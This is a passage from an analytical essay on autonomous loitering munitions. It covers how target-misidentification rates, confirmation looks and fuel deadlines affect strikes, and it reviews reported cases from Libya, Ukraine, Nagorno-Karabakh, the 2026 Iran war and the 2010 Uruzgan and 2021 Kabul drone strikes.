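None of these scores converts directly into a misreading rate for the model. As an illustration, if unfamiliar conditions cut recognition of the target from 90% to 60% and raised the misreading rate from 1% to 3%, the share of right strikes would fall from 37.5% to 12%. Decoys could have a similar effect, since enemies build them to look like the target. Ten decoys in the 300 square km, each with an even chance of being misread as the target on every pass, would also reduce the share to 12%. Many of those wrong strikes would hit only plywood or canvas, which wastes the weapon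 but may harm nobody.

These tests all used recorded images, so they do not measure how often weapons misidentify objects in combat. There is little public information about combat use. Bode and Watts studied loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and found that gaps in the open sources limited what they could learn even about how people had controlled the weapons. The benchmarks support the claim that error rates rise in unfamiliar conditions, but they cannot show whether the true rate for any fielded weapon is nearer 0.1% or 10%. That difference matters because, in the model, most strikes are right at 0.1% and almost none are at 10%.

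### Looking again before striking

The model so far assumes that the weapon strikes at its first alert, which ignores an advantage of long endurance. A missile with seconds left to fly may have no alternative, but a weapon with hours left can circle and look again. The same software, another weapon or a person can take the second look, although a person who reviews alerts for hours has weaknesses too. On this view, time makes careful identification possible, and a short flight is more dangerous than a long one.

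For machines, the arithmetic strongly supports this argument if errors are independent. Suppose that the weapon strikes only when a second look confirms the first, and that the second look takes no time, confirms 90% of true alerts and repeats only 1% of the mistakes. The share of strikes that are right rises from 37.5% to 98%. In an area with no target, the chance of a wrong strike within six hours drops from 99% to 4%. The rate of true alerts that lead to a strike falls modestly, from 0.45 to 0.405 an hour.

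The benefit shrinks quickly when errors repeat:

| Share of mistakes that the second look repeats | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 90% | 37.5% |

In the last row, the second look confirms true and false alerts equally often, so it adds no information. A second look may add almost as little if the same sensor views the same parked vehicle from the same side a few seconds later. A view from another side, or after the object has moved, is more likely to expose a false alert.

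Jacques simulated two munitions that followed the same path in search of a single target, and compared letting each attack independently with having both attack only after the second had confirmed what the first had found. Where false attacks were frequent, requiring confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 20% to 49%. Where they were rare, it lowered the chance from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. Schulz reports a similar benefit from earlier studies at the same institute, in which several munitions identified targets more accurately by working together.

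Jacques measures success by the destruction of the target, and a wrong strike counts against the mission because it uses up a munition. Anyone concerned about the people near a look-alike would weigh the small loss of success in the second case differently, because confirmation reduces the rate of false attacks in both cases. But when confirmation fails, two warheads hit the wrong object instead of one.

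His comparison probably overstates the benefit, because it assumes that the two munitions make errors independently. He warns elsewhere in the paper that this is not strictly true, and that he expects errors to repeat most when munitions fly the same path in the same direction, as these two did.

A second look also helps when the intelligence is old, but how much again depends on how often it repeats the first look's mistakes. With the target that leaves after two hours on average, only 2% of strikes made after four hours would be right if the weapon struck at its first alert. A second look would raise this to 72% if its errors were independent of the first look's, but to only 5% if it repeated half of them. After four hours the target has almost certainly gone, so even a moderate rate of repeated errors produces far more alerts than the target can.

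A second look may also leave some doubts about a strike unsettled, because it tests whether the object matches the target profile. It may miss a bus that has stopped beside a real radar truck, or miss that fighters have left a house.

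## What has happened when weapons chose their own targets?

The weapons in the worked examples search for hours, but the public cases of autonomous strikes mostly involve small drones that can fly for about an hour. No case has a full published record of what people set before launch, how long the weapon searched and why it struck where it did. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers, wreckage or officials on one side of a war.

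### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there, reported that Tripoli government forces had pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops a year earlier. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the troops and their supply convoys. It added that users had programmed the weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

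Many newspapers took this to mean that an autonomous drone had killed people for the first time. But the panel did not describe any specific strike in which a Kargu-2 had picked its target, and it gave no search area, flight time or victim. It also wrote that the weapons had "remotely engaged" the convoys, which could mean that operators were flying them. The lack of a data link does not prove that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone with last-mile autonomy can also finish its attack after the link fails. The word "find" suggests that the drones searched for targets themselves, but the panel did not explain what evidence it had for this.

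The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. It had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy and a reputational reason to deny it later, so neither statement is strong evidence of what soldiers did in Libya. The panel showed that the weapon had reached the country, but not that its software had selected anyone. The Kargu-2 can stay in the air for only about half an hour, so any search would have been short.

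### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a report published on 10 June 2026 described a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ukrainian forces reportedly switched their drones to a "Terminator mode", in which the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two soldiers.

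People chose the area, and software supposedly chose the targets within it. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the result, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If this is accurate, the software did not need to distinguish soldiers who were fighting from civilians or from soldiers who were surrendering. The users had already treated everyone in the area as a target, so civilians and surrendering soldiers were safe only if the users were right that none were there.

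The drones may not have selected any targets. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, notes in Salon that the drones were reportedly preprogrammed. If someone had given each drone its own point in the field to hit, ten explosions could have killed two soldiers without any software recognising them. Video of the drones turning towards people, or a log of what their cameras detected, would help settle this.

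The main witness makes drones, and Small Wars Journal treats the report as unconfirmed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not give the size of the selected area or the length of the search. Quadcopters carrying explosives usually fly for minutes, so a search of several hours is very unlikely.

### Russia's V2U, from 2025

There is much more physical evidence about the V2U, because Ukraine has recovered a number of them. It is a propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in the Sumy region. By mid-May, Russia was using 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has examined recovered V2Us.

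The Russian V2U drone carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. It probably navigates by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes Ukraine's defence intelligence service as saying that the drone's key feature is the ability "to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the software includes YOLOv5, a widely used program for detecting objects in images.

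These parts show that a V2U could have selected a target, but early versions also had a mobile-network modem and a Ukrainian SIM card, and an operator could fly them by watching their video. The same drone might therefore have been autonomous on one flight and remotely piloted on the next.

This makes the best-known V2U attack harder to interpret. Beskrestnov said that in May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived towards parked vehicles and people at a market. He thought the drones had detected the vehicles and the crowd and chosen to attack. CSIS says more confidently that the drones left a preplanned mission to attack targets they had found themselves.

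But CSIS also reports that V2Us intercepted that June and July contained modems. Unless the drones used in May were different, an operator could have been directing at least some of them. A witness could have seen the circling and the dive, but not the mission plan or whether anyone was using the modem link. The outcome is also unclear, since Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls it an "attempted strike", and neither that article nor Long War Journal gives casualty figures.

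Long War Journal offers two explanations for the strike if the drones did select the market themselves. The software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. The first would be a software error, while in the second the software would have worked as intended and people would have made the decision that put civilians at risk. Calibre Defence points out that a drone could hardly identify a military user of a civilian car unless it detected soldiers in uniform getting in.

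The operator's role is clearer for later V2Us. In Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov reports that Ukraine had found at least three with no modem. CSIS says the same of drones recovered in October and November 2025. Without a communication channel, nobody could have approved or vetoed a strike after launch. Russia probably left out the modems because Ukraine could jam a communication link. Beskrestnov feared that such a drone could fly alone along a road or railway, looking for something to attack, much like the searches in the earlier examples. He was describing what the drone could do, not a documented flight.

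### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The first official count was two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India.

The fullest account is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the investigators who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises it, identifies the drones as Molniyas. The standard Molniya is a cheap plywood aircraft that an operator controls by radio. These drones had a camera and a Jetson Orin computer, but no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing the autonomous version in the area since May.

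Before launch, people chose a petrol station 14 km from the front line as the drone's destination, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. They loaded the drone with pictures of the terrain to keep it on course and software trained to recognise certain kinds of object. As the drone approached, the software selected what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The intended search area therefore seems to have been little larger than the station, and the search could have lasted only the final part of a short flight.

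Writers who accept these facts disagree about how to classify the weapon. Hindustan Times says that the operators sent it to an area without designating a target and left it to find a type of object it had been trained to recognise. On this account, the weapon was autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reached the same conclusion, telling the New York Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. McAuliffe calls it a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting", because people had selected the station and the software only picked the final aim point.

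The official definitions do not resolve whether the weapon was autonomous. Under the ICRC's definition, it looks autonomous if the users did not know which object at the station would trigger the strike. Under the American definition, it may be only semi-autonomous, because "the propane tanks at this station" might count as a specific group that an operator had selected, whereas "any propane tank on the way to the station" would not.

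The published accounts describe the objects that the software could recognise, but not the limits on where it could attack them. They do not show what the drone would have done if it had seen a similar tank in a farmyard on the way, or had found no tank at the station. If the software started looking for targets only at the station and could attack nothing elsewhere, McAuliffe's description fits better. If it would have accepted a match anywhere along the route, it was searching for targets in the full sense.

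Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* explains that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, so the deaths did not result from its choice of target. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "Machines are making decisions to strike". That may well be true, but this drone crashed before it reached whatever target it had selected. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same building, and a pilot watching the video might or might not have avoided it. The strike is therefore evidence that sending an unsupervised drone low over a city is dangerous, but it provides little evidence of how often software mistakes one object for another.

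### Why investigators needed to read the computer

Investigators could establish fairly easily that nobody had been flying the Zaporizhzhia drones by radio. The drones had no antennas for reaching an operator, and air-defence crews detected no transmissions from them. No person, therefore, approved the strike by radio during the flight. The software still may not have selected a target, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates without a radio link.

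The camera and computer in a wrecked Molniya are ambiguous evidence too, because they could have been there for navigation, for following a target that a person had marked, or for selecting a target without human input. A drone may need both just to navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. CSIS reports that mass-produced Molniyas already have simple machine vision for following targets. Once an operator has marked a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, and continues the attack if the radio link fails. This is called last-mile autonomy, and the software does not recognise what kind of object it is following.

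Investigators could read the drone's software only because the Russians had not encrypted its Jetson module. According to Ukrainian officials, specialists found terrain pictures and code that listed the types of object the drone had been trained to attack. If the module had been encrypted, the lack of an antenna would still have ruled out an operator controlling the drone by radio, but investigators would have had to guess whether it was looking for propane tanks or flying to a fixed point.

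Readable code can show what a drone was able to attack, but it cannot show what the software recognised in the last seconds of a flight unless the computer also saved its detections. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the remains of two other drones, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. Tom's Hardware reports that modules from the attack itself were also unencrypted. The public therefore has to rely mainly on Ukrainian officials' account of the fatal drone, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that the targeting was autonomous.

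Even so, this is the best-documented of the lethal cases. Reporters photographed the modules in the two drones they saw, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The investigators' explanation also fits the missing antennas, the radio silence and the code. Outsiders have examined no comparable evidence for the Kargu-2 or the Bakhmut test.

The record of such strikes is probably incomplete. Drones that work as intended destroy their own computers, so investigators learn most from those that fail to explode. Meduza reports that some of the Russian AI drones stayed largely intact because they did not detonate. If Russia starts to encrypt its modules, investigators may not be able to tell how even an intact drone selected its target. Claims that a strike was "the first" of its kind are therefore uncertain, since an earlier one might have left no readable evidence. Hindustan Times concludes that any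 rule that allowed last-mile autonomy but banned weapons that choose their own targets would depend on this kind of evidence.

### Has a search of several hours ended in a lethal strike?

No public account establishes that a flying weapon searched for hours without human supervision and then killed someone. The drones in the cases above could hardly have done so, because they cannot stay in the air long enough.

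Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* gives the V2U an endurance of up to one hour at 60 km/h. Long War Journal mentions a petrol version with a range of at least 100 km. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) gives the standard Molniya a range of up to 40 km, while CSIS gives up to 80 km for the later Molniya-2. The table converts these ranges into flight times by assuming every drone flies at 60 km/h, which overstates the time for any faster drone.

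| Weapon | Reported range or endurance | Approximate time in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 | About 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Standard Molniya | Up to 40 km | 40 minutes |
| V2U, electric | Up to 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Molniya-2 | Up to 80 km | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| V2U, petrol | At least 100 km | 1 hour 40 minutes or more |
| Harpy | 2.5 or 9 hours, depending on the source | 2.5 or 9 hours |

These times include the flight to the target area, so the time left for searching would be shorter. CSIS also describes a V2U that can fly much longer because it carries extra batteries instead of a warhead, but that version is for reconnaissance and cannot strike.

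The Harpy and the Harop are the weapons that have most plausibly carried out long autonomous searches, but it is hard to find out how their users operated them. In April 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, Armenian officials said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying volunteers and killed seven people. A bus does not emit a radar signal, so the weapon's anti-radar seeker could not have found it. An operator probably saw the bus on the video and chose to attack it, which would make this a supervised strike. Azerbaijan used Harops again in the 2020 war, including against air defences, but public accounts of those attacks rarely establish whether the seeker or an operator selected the target.

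The same doubt applies to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India said it had attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan, and Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops. Indian press reports also mentioned Harpies. A Harpy that hit a radar would almost certainly have selected it without an operator, since that is how the weapon works. But it might have circled for hours or detected the radar within minutes of arriving, and neither government has published the launch and impact times that would show which.

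In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had used a drone with no radio link to a pilot, which chose its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that the targets were fuel stores and military equipment. There are no reports of deaths. Fedorov gave no date for the strikes, and the accounts do not include the length of the flights.

Mines are an exception if they count as autonomous weapons, as they do under the ICRC's definition. They have killed people months or years after being laid, often long after the fighting that explained their use had ended. This is strong evidence that a weapon can outlast the reasons for activating it. But a mine stays in place and reacts to whatever comes close, so its record cannot provide an error rate for a drone that flies over hundreds of square kilometres comparing vehicles with a target profile.

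Claims about long missions by flying weapons are therefore based on models, software tests and reasoning from much shorter flights. The shorter flights make it credible that armies will launch weapons that nobody can recall, and they show how hard it can be to establish afterwards what the software selected. They provide almost no evidence about information that goes out of date during a flight. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, was a fixed target, and the people who launched the drone knew where it was.

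The lack of a documented case is also weak evidence that long missions are safe. Armed forces seldom publish flight times or operating modes, and a wrong strike after six hours of searching could look the same from the ground as one after six minutes. To test the model of look-alikes, researchers would need to know when the last report on the target arrived, when the weapon began to search, how many objects it rejected, and what it hit. An army that has fired Harpies at radars may have some of this information, but it might not know how many objects the weapon rejected, because the Harpy has no two-way data link and destroys itself when it strikes.

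## How does persistence change the tempo of strikes and the decision to strike?

American forces divide an attack on a single target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers often call the sequence the "kill chain". Someone finds a possible target, fixes its position and identity, and tracks it if it moves. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the danger to civilians and ask a commander for approval. A crew then engages, or strikes, the target, and someone assesses the damage.

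### The delays that disappear

A platform that both finds the target and carries the warhead removes some of the delays in this cycle and leaves others unchanged. The times in the table are invented.

| Step | Surveillance drone, then a separate strike aircraft | Loitering munition with an operator | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Seconds |
| Pass the target to another crew | 3 minutes | None | None |
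| Review and approve | 15 minutes, while the aircraft flies | 15 minutes | Before launch |
| Reach the target | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total from detection to strike | 28 minutes | 21 minutes | About 1 minute |

When a separate aircraft has to fly in, reviewing the target does not delay the strike, because staff can finish the review before the aircraft arrives. If they cut the review from 15 minutes to 5, the strike still comes after 28 minutes. With a munition already overhead, the same cut brings the strike forward from 21 minutes to 11. So the armed platform saves seven minutes by itself and another ten if staff shorten the review. This gives a commander who is afraid of losing the target a new reason to hurry the lawyers and analysts.

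The last step of a strike, assessing the result, can be harder with a loitering munition because it destroys its own camera when it hits, while a Reaper can keep filming the scene after it fires a missile. Unless another aircraft is watching, it may take some time for anyone to learn that the munition hit the wrong truck, and the same mistake can happen again an hour later.

### From deliberate to dynamic targeting

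Deliberate targeting means planning strikes in advance, while dynamic targeting means striking targets that staff find or confirm during an operation. Persistent platforms shift work from deliberate to dynamic targeting, because there is little point in sending one to search for hours unless it may strike what it finds.

A planned target can go through a long process. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on identifying and approving targets. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. When a drone finds a truck at 15:00 and the truck may leave at 15:20, either all of these people do their work within twenty minutes or some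 of them do not take part.

Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that soldiers can practise quick, rule-of-thumb responses but cannot speed up slow, reflective reasoning, which people are reluctant to do even when they have time. She proposes doing this reasoning before the mission through an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first rehearse with the system in simulations that slow down very fast operations and speed up very slow ones, such as a submarine's long patrol, so that people could follow them.

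Devitt's proposal suits a long autonomous mission better than a quick operator review does, but it changes what people review. Before launch, a lawyer can examine the search area, the target profile and the time limit, but not the particular truck that the weapon will select five hours later. Such a mission looks like deliberate targeting because people planned and approved it in advance, yet the weapon selects its target dynamically and nobody reviews that choice. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this approach to satisfy legal and ethical concerns.

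Dynamic targeting does not have to be hasty. If a truck's crew has gone to sleep, a drone can watch the truck all night while staff look for reasons not to strike. The hurry comes from fear that the target will escape or attack, and persistence can relieve that fear if the drone can follow the target wherever it goes.

### The American doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time from detecting a target to striking it, and to "increase the tempo of operations". According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, these predictions appear in a new chapter on the future of targeting in the revised joint doctrine. The passage quoted earlier, on AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, comes from the same chapter, which also states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely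 autonomous systems".

The document also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and acknowledges that relying on AI exclusively raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but Bloomberg found that the doctrine does not supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tool they use.

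A Pentagon official, asked about the changes, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. The official did not say which decisions count as critical. Other American commanders make a similar distinction. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

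A faster tempo makes that line harder to maintain. If software initiates an action every 90 seconds and a person needs five minutes to check one properly, one person can check fewer than a third of them. The commander can add more monitors, slow the software down, or let most actions go ahead unchecked. Only the last option keeps the extra speed without adding staff, so it will tempt any headquarters that is short of people.

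The new doctrine may also improve the checks. Bloomberg reports that it includes new material on reducing civilian harm and that its drafters expect AI to check whether data from several platforms agree. Several targeting experts hoped that software would compare target lists with public sites such as Google Maps and flag oddities for a person to examine. The services have begun to follow the joint text. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces a revised targeting publication with 50 changed definitions, recent changes to dynamic targeting and new requirements on civilian harm. How much these requirements slow down a strike will depend on how commanders apply them. The new joint doctrine is not public, and the latest public version dates from 2018.

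### Strike rates in the 2026 Iran war

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how fast a modern air force can strike. According to the Los Angeles Times, it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a later figure of 5,500 from Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East. By 13 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

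Over the 45 days to 13 April, 13,000 targets average about 290 a day, or somewhat more if the bombing stopped earlier, so the average was probably well below the first day's rate. A fast start would be expected if staff had prepared a long list before the war and crews struck much of it at once. The first day's strikes relied mainly on deliberate targeting and did not require any weapon to loiter over Iran searching for targets.

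AI sped up preparation for the attack. Staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and coordinating operations. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven did much of this work in several minutes. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

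These figures count targets processed, not strikes carried out. They also don't show that the first day's strikes depended on the new models. If Maven could already process 1,000 targets a day, staff could have prepared a list of that length in a day or two without the new models. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft, missiles and crews are available, how well the enemy can defend itself, and how fast political leaders want to go. Here, the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault. To measure what AI contributed, researchers would need to compare similar campaigns with and without it, or at least know how long each target spent at each step.

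The Iran strike totals are even harder to attribute to persistence, because they do not separate planned targets from those that crews found in flight, or strikes by loitering munitions from strikes by cruise missiles and bombers. A weapon that waits for hours before it strikes may lower the number of strikes per weapon per day, although it shortens the time between a target's appearance and the strike. Tempo can mean strikes per day or minutes from detection to impact, and the Iran figures measure only strikes per day.

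A high strike rate does not prove that reviews were careless either. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which seven people working continuously, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, could complete in 24 hours. Staff can also review targets weeks before a strike, but somebody then has to check that the information behind each approval is still true.

In one strike on the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The military's main database still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that satellite images had shown changes to the site for almost a decade. An analyst had noted changes as early as 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the database. The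 decision to launch may have been recent, but the information behind it was years out of date. A Tomahawk flies for hours at most, so the flight added almost nothing to the information's age.

The public knows the inquiry's findings only through anonymous officials, so they are provisional. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, though officials described the report as all but complete for months. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data. Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old data for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

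### Patience and the end of the fuel

Time over a target lets an operator check again what the object is and reconsider when and whether to strike. If a truck stops at a farmhouse, the operator can wait for it to leave, and can call off the attack if children appear. Supporters of loitering munitions therefore have a good argument that endurance is safer than speed when an operator is involved.

However, an expendable munition with no way to land is lost whether or not it strikes. Its operator has time at the start of the mission but faces a deadline at the end. Simple arithmetic shows how this deadline can change a decision even if the operator stays calm and reasons well.

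Suppose a commander gives a value of +10 to destroying the right target and −30 to striking a wrong one. These numbers are arbitrary, and no figure can really stand for a family's death, but any commander who weighs a risk makes some comparison of this kind. After an hour of watching, the operator is 80% sure that the truck is a launcher. The expected value of striking now is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2

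Suppose that waiting another hour would show whether the truck is a launcher, but that the truck has a 50% chance of escaping during that hour. The operator would then strike only if the truck stayed and was confirmed as a launcher. Waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = +4, which is higher than that of striking now, so the operator waits.

Now suppose that the battery has two minutes left. The operator has the same evidence but can no longer wait, so must choose between striking (+2) and giving up (0). On these values the operator should strike. One in five such strikes hits the wrong target, and with more battery life the operator would have avoided all of these errors. The deadline has lowered the standard of evidence for a strike, even though nobody was careless.

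The munition's value changes this calculation only slightly. If the weapon could land and fly again, striking would use it up. If it is worth 1 on the same scale, the confidence needed for a strike to be worthwhile rises from 75% to 77.5%. Reluctance to end a mission without striking might affect the operator more. Someone who has watched a truck for five hours may hate to come home with nothing, and a unit with few munitions may resent losing one in an empty field. Those feelings could push people to strike at 60% or 50% confidence, where the expected value is clearly negative.

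The deadline mostly disappears if a second weapon arrives before the first runs out of fuel, or if a surveillance drone can keep following the truck. The pressure to strike is greatest for a small unit with one munition and no other aircraft. Frustration does not affect an autonomous weapon, but its designers and users have to choose what it does when its fuel runs low. If it keeps the same target profile to the end, the deadline does not lower the standard for a strike, but the intelligence about the target is out of date by then.

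Two American strikes that killed civilians allow a partial test of these ideas. In both cases, people were in charge throughout, the strike followed hours of drone surveillance, and official investigators studied it afterwards. Neither involved an expendable munition.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) recounts that three helicopters took off at 02:45 from a remote American base in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, escorted by an AC-130, a large crewed gunship. US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers were on an operation against insurgents near the village of Khod. The Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians* reports that a Predator drone operated from an air base in Nevada spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles from the troops.

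At 05:31 the gunship's commander warned that "we are right at the outer limit of our fuel". Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* explains that the gunship could stay for at most five more minutes unless it had a mission to fire. The ground commander therefore faced something like the deadline in the example, since the most powerful weapon overhead was about to leave. But the people in charge had other aircraft, so the deadline passed without a strike. The drone kept watching, and helicopters eventually fired missiles and rockets into the convoy.

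The waiting then ended in a mistaken strike for other reasons. The ground commander believed that the vehicles carried fighters, but the people in them were civilians. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* describes the supposed threat as a Taliban force trying to outflank the troops, while CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* describes it as reinforcements for militants in the village. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

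In the extra hours before the strike, observers saw evidence that should have stopped it, including two children among the vehicles. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes the redacted report as calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The ground commander was miles from the convoy and depended on what others told him about it.

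Newspapers focused on the drone crew, but McHale also blamed poorly functioning command posts, which had failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis he needed. The *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) lists problems of communication, experience and decision-making among both ground and air units. A longer watch gives more people more chances to notice something important, such as a child, but it helps only if they can tell the person who gives the order and that person is willing to change the decision.

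### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The Kabul strike has a more exact public timeline. Three days earlier, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport during the evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said in a briefing that leaders at the airport and in the strike cell had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some reports supported each other, some conflicted, and a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly.

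| Local time | What the drones observed |
|---|---|
| 08:52 | A white Corolla arrives at a compound that analysts link to ISIS-K. A man there hands over a bag |
| 09:35 | The car reaches a second compound, which includes an aid organisation's office |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs |
| 14:00 | The car returns to the aid office. Men later load it with what analysts take to be explosives |
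| 16:39 | The last passenger gets out |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard about three km from the airport |
| 16:53 | A Hellfire missile hits it |

The missile killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the aid organisation. The news outlet Coffee or Die reports that the jugs held water. It also cites a contract drone pilot who does not consider eight hours a long time to watch someone.

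As many as six Reapers watched the first compound that morning, and McKenzie said that the team followed the same car all day. The team never confused it with another Corolla, so the tracking step worked. The error came in the fix step, when analysts decided what the car was. Hours of excellent tracking could not correct that error, because the drones removed almost all doubt about where the car was but very little about who was in it.

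McKenzie stressed that "this was not a rushed strike", because the team had watched the car for eight hours. He also told reporters that the team "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life", meaning a record of someone's habits over days or weeks. Both statements can be true. The team had watched the place where it hit the car for only two minutes. It struck once the car had stopped because that was supposed to reduce the danger to bystanders, and because officers feared that the car could reach the airport within moments.

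*Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) reports that investigators found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, roughly when the car arrived. McKenzie said that a later look at the footage showed a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Watching a moving target for a long time reveals little about the civilians around its next stop, so the check for bystanders must start over when a car parks somewhere new.

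McKenzie does not give fuel as a reason for the timing in his account. The deadline came from what the team believed about the threat. This weakens any claim that a longer-lasting drone would have prevented the strike. Even with six Reapers and unlimited fuel, the team would still have feared a bomb, seen the car parked and had two minutes to act.

### Why more watching can make people more certain and no more accurate

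Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the second investigation, which was independent of the first. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of his classified report, records that his team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved in the strike. He found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors, together with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

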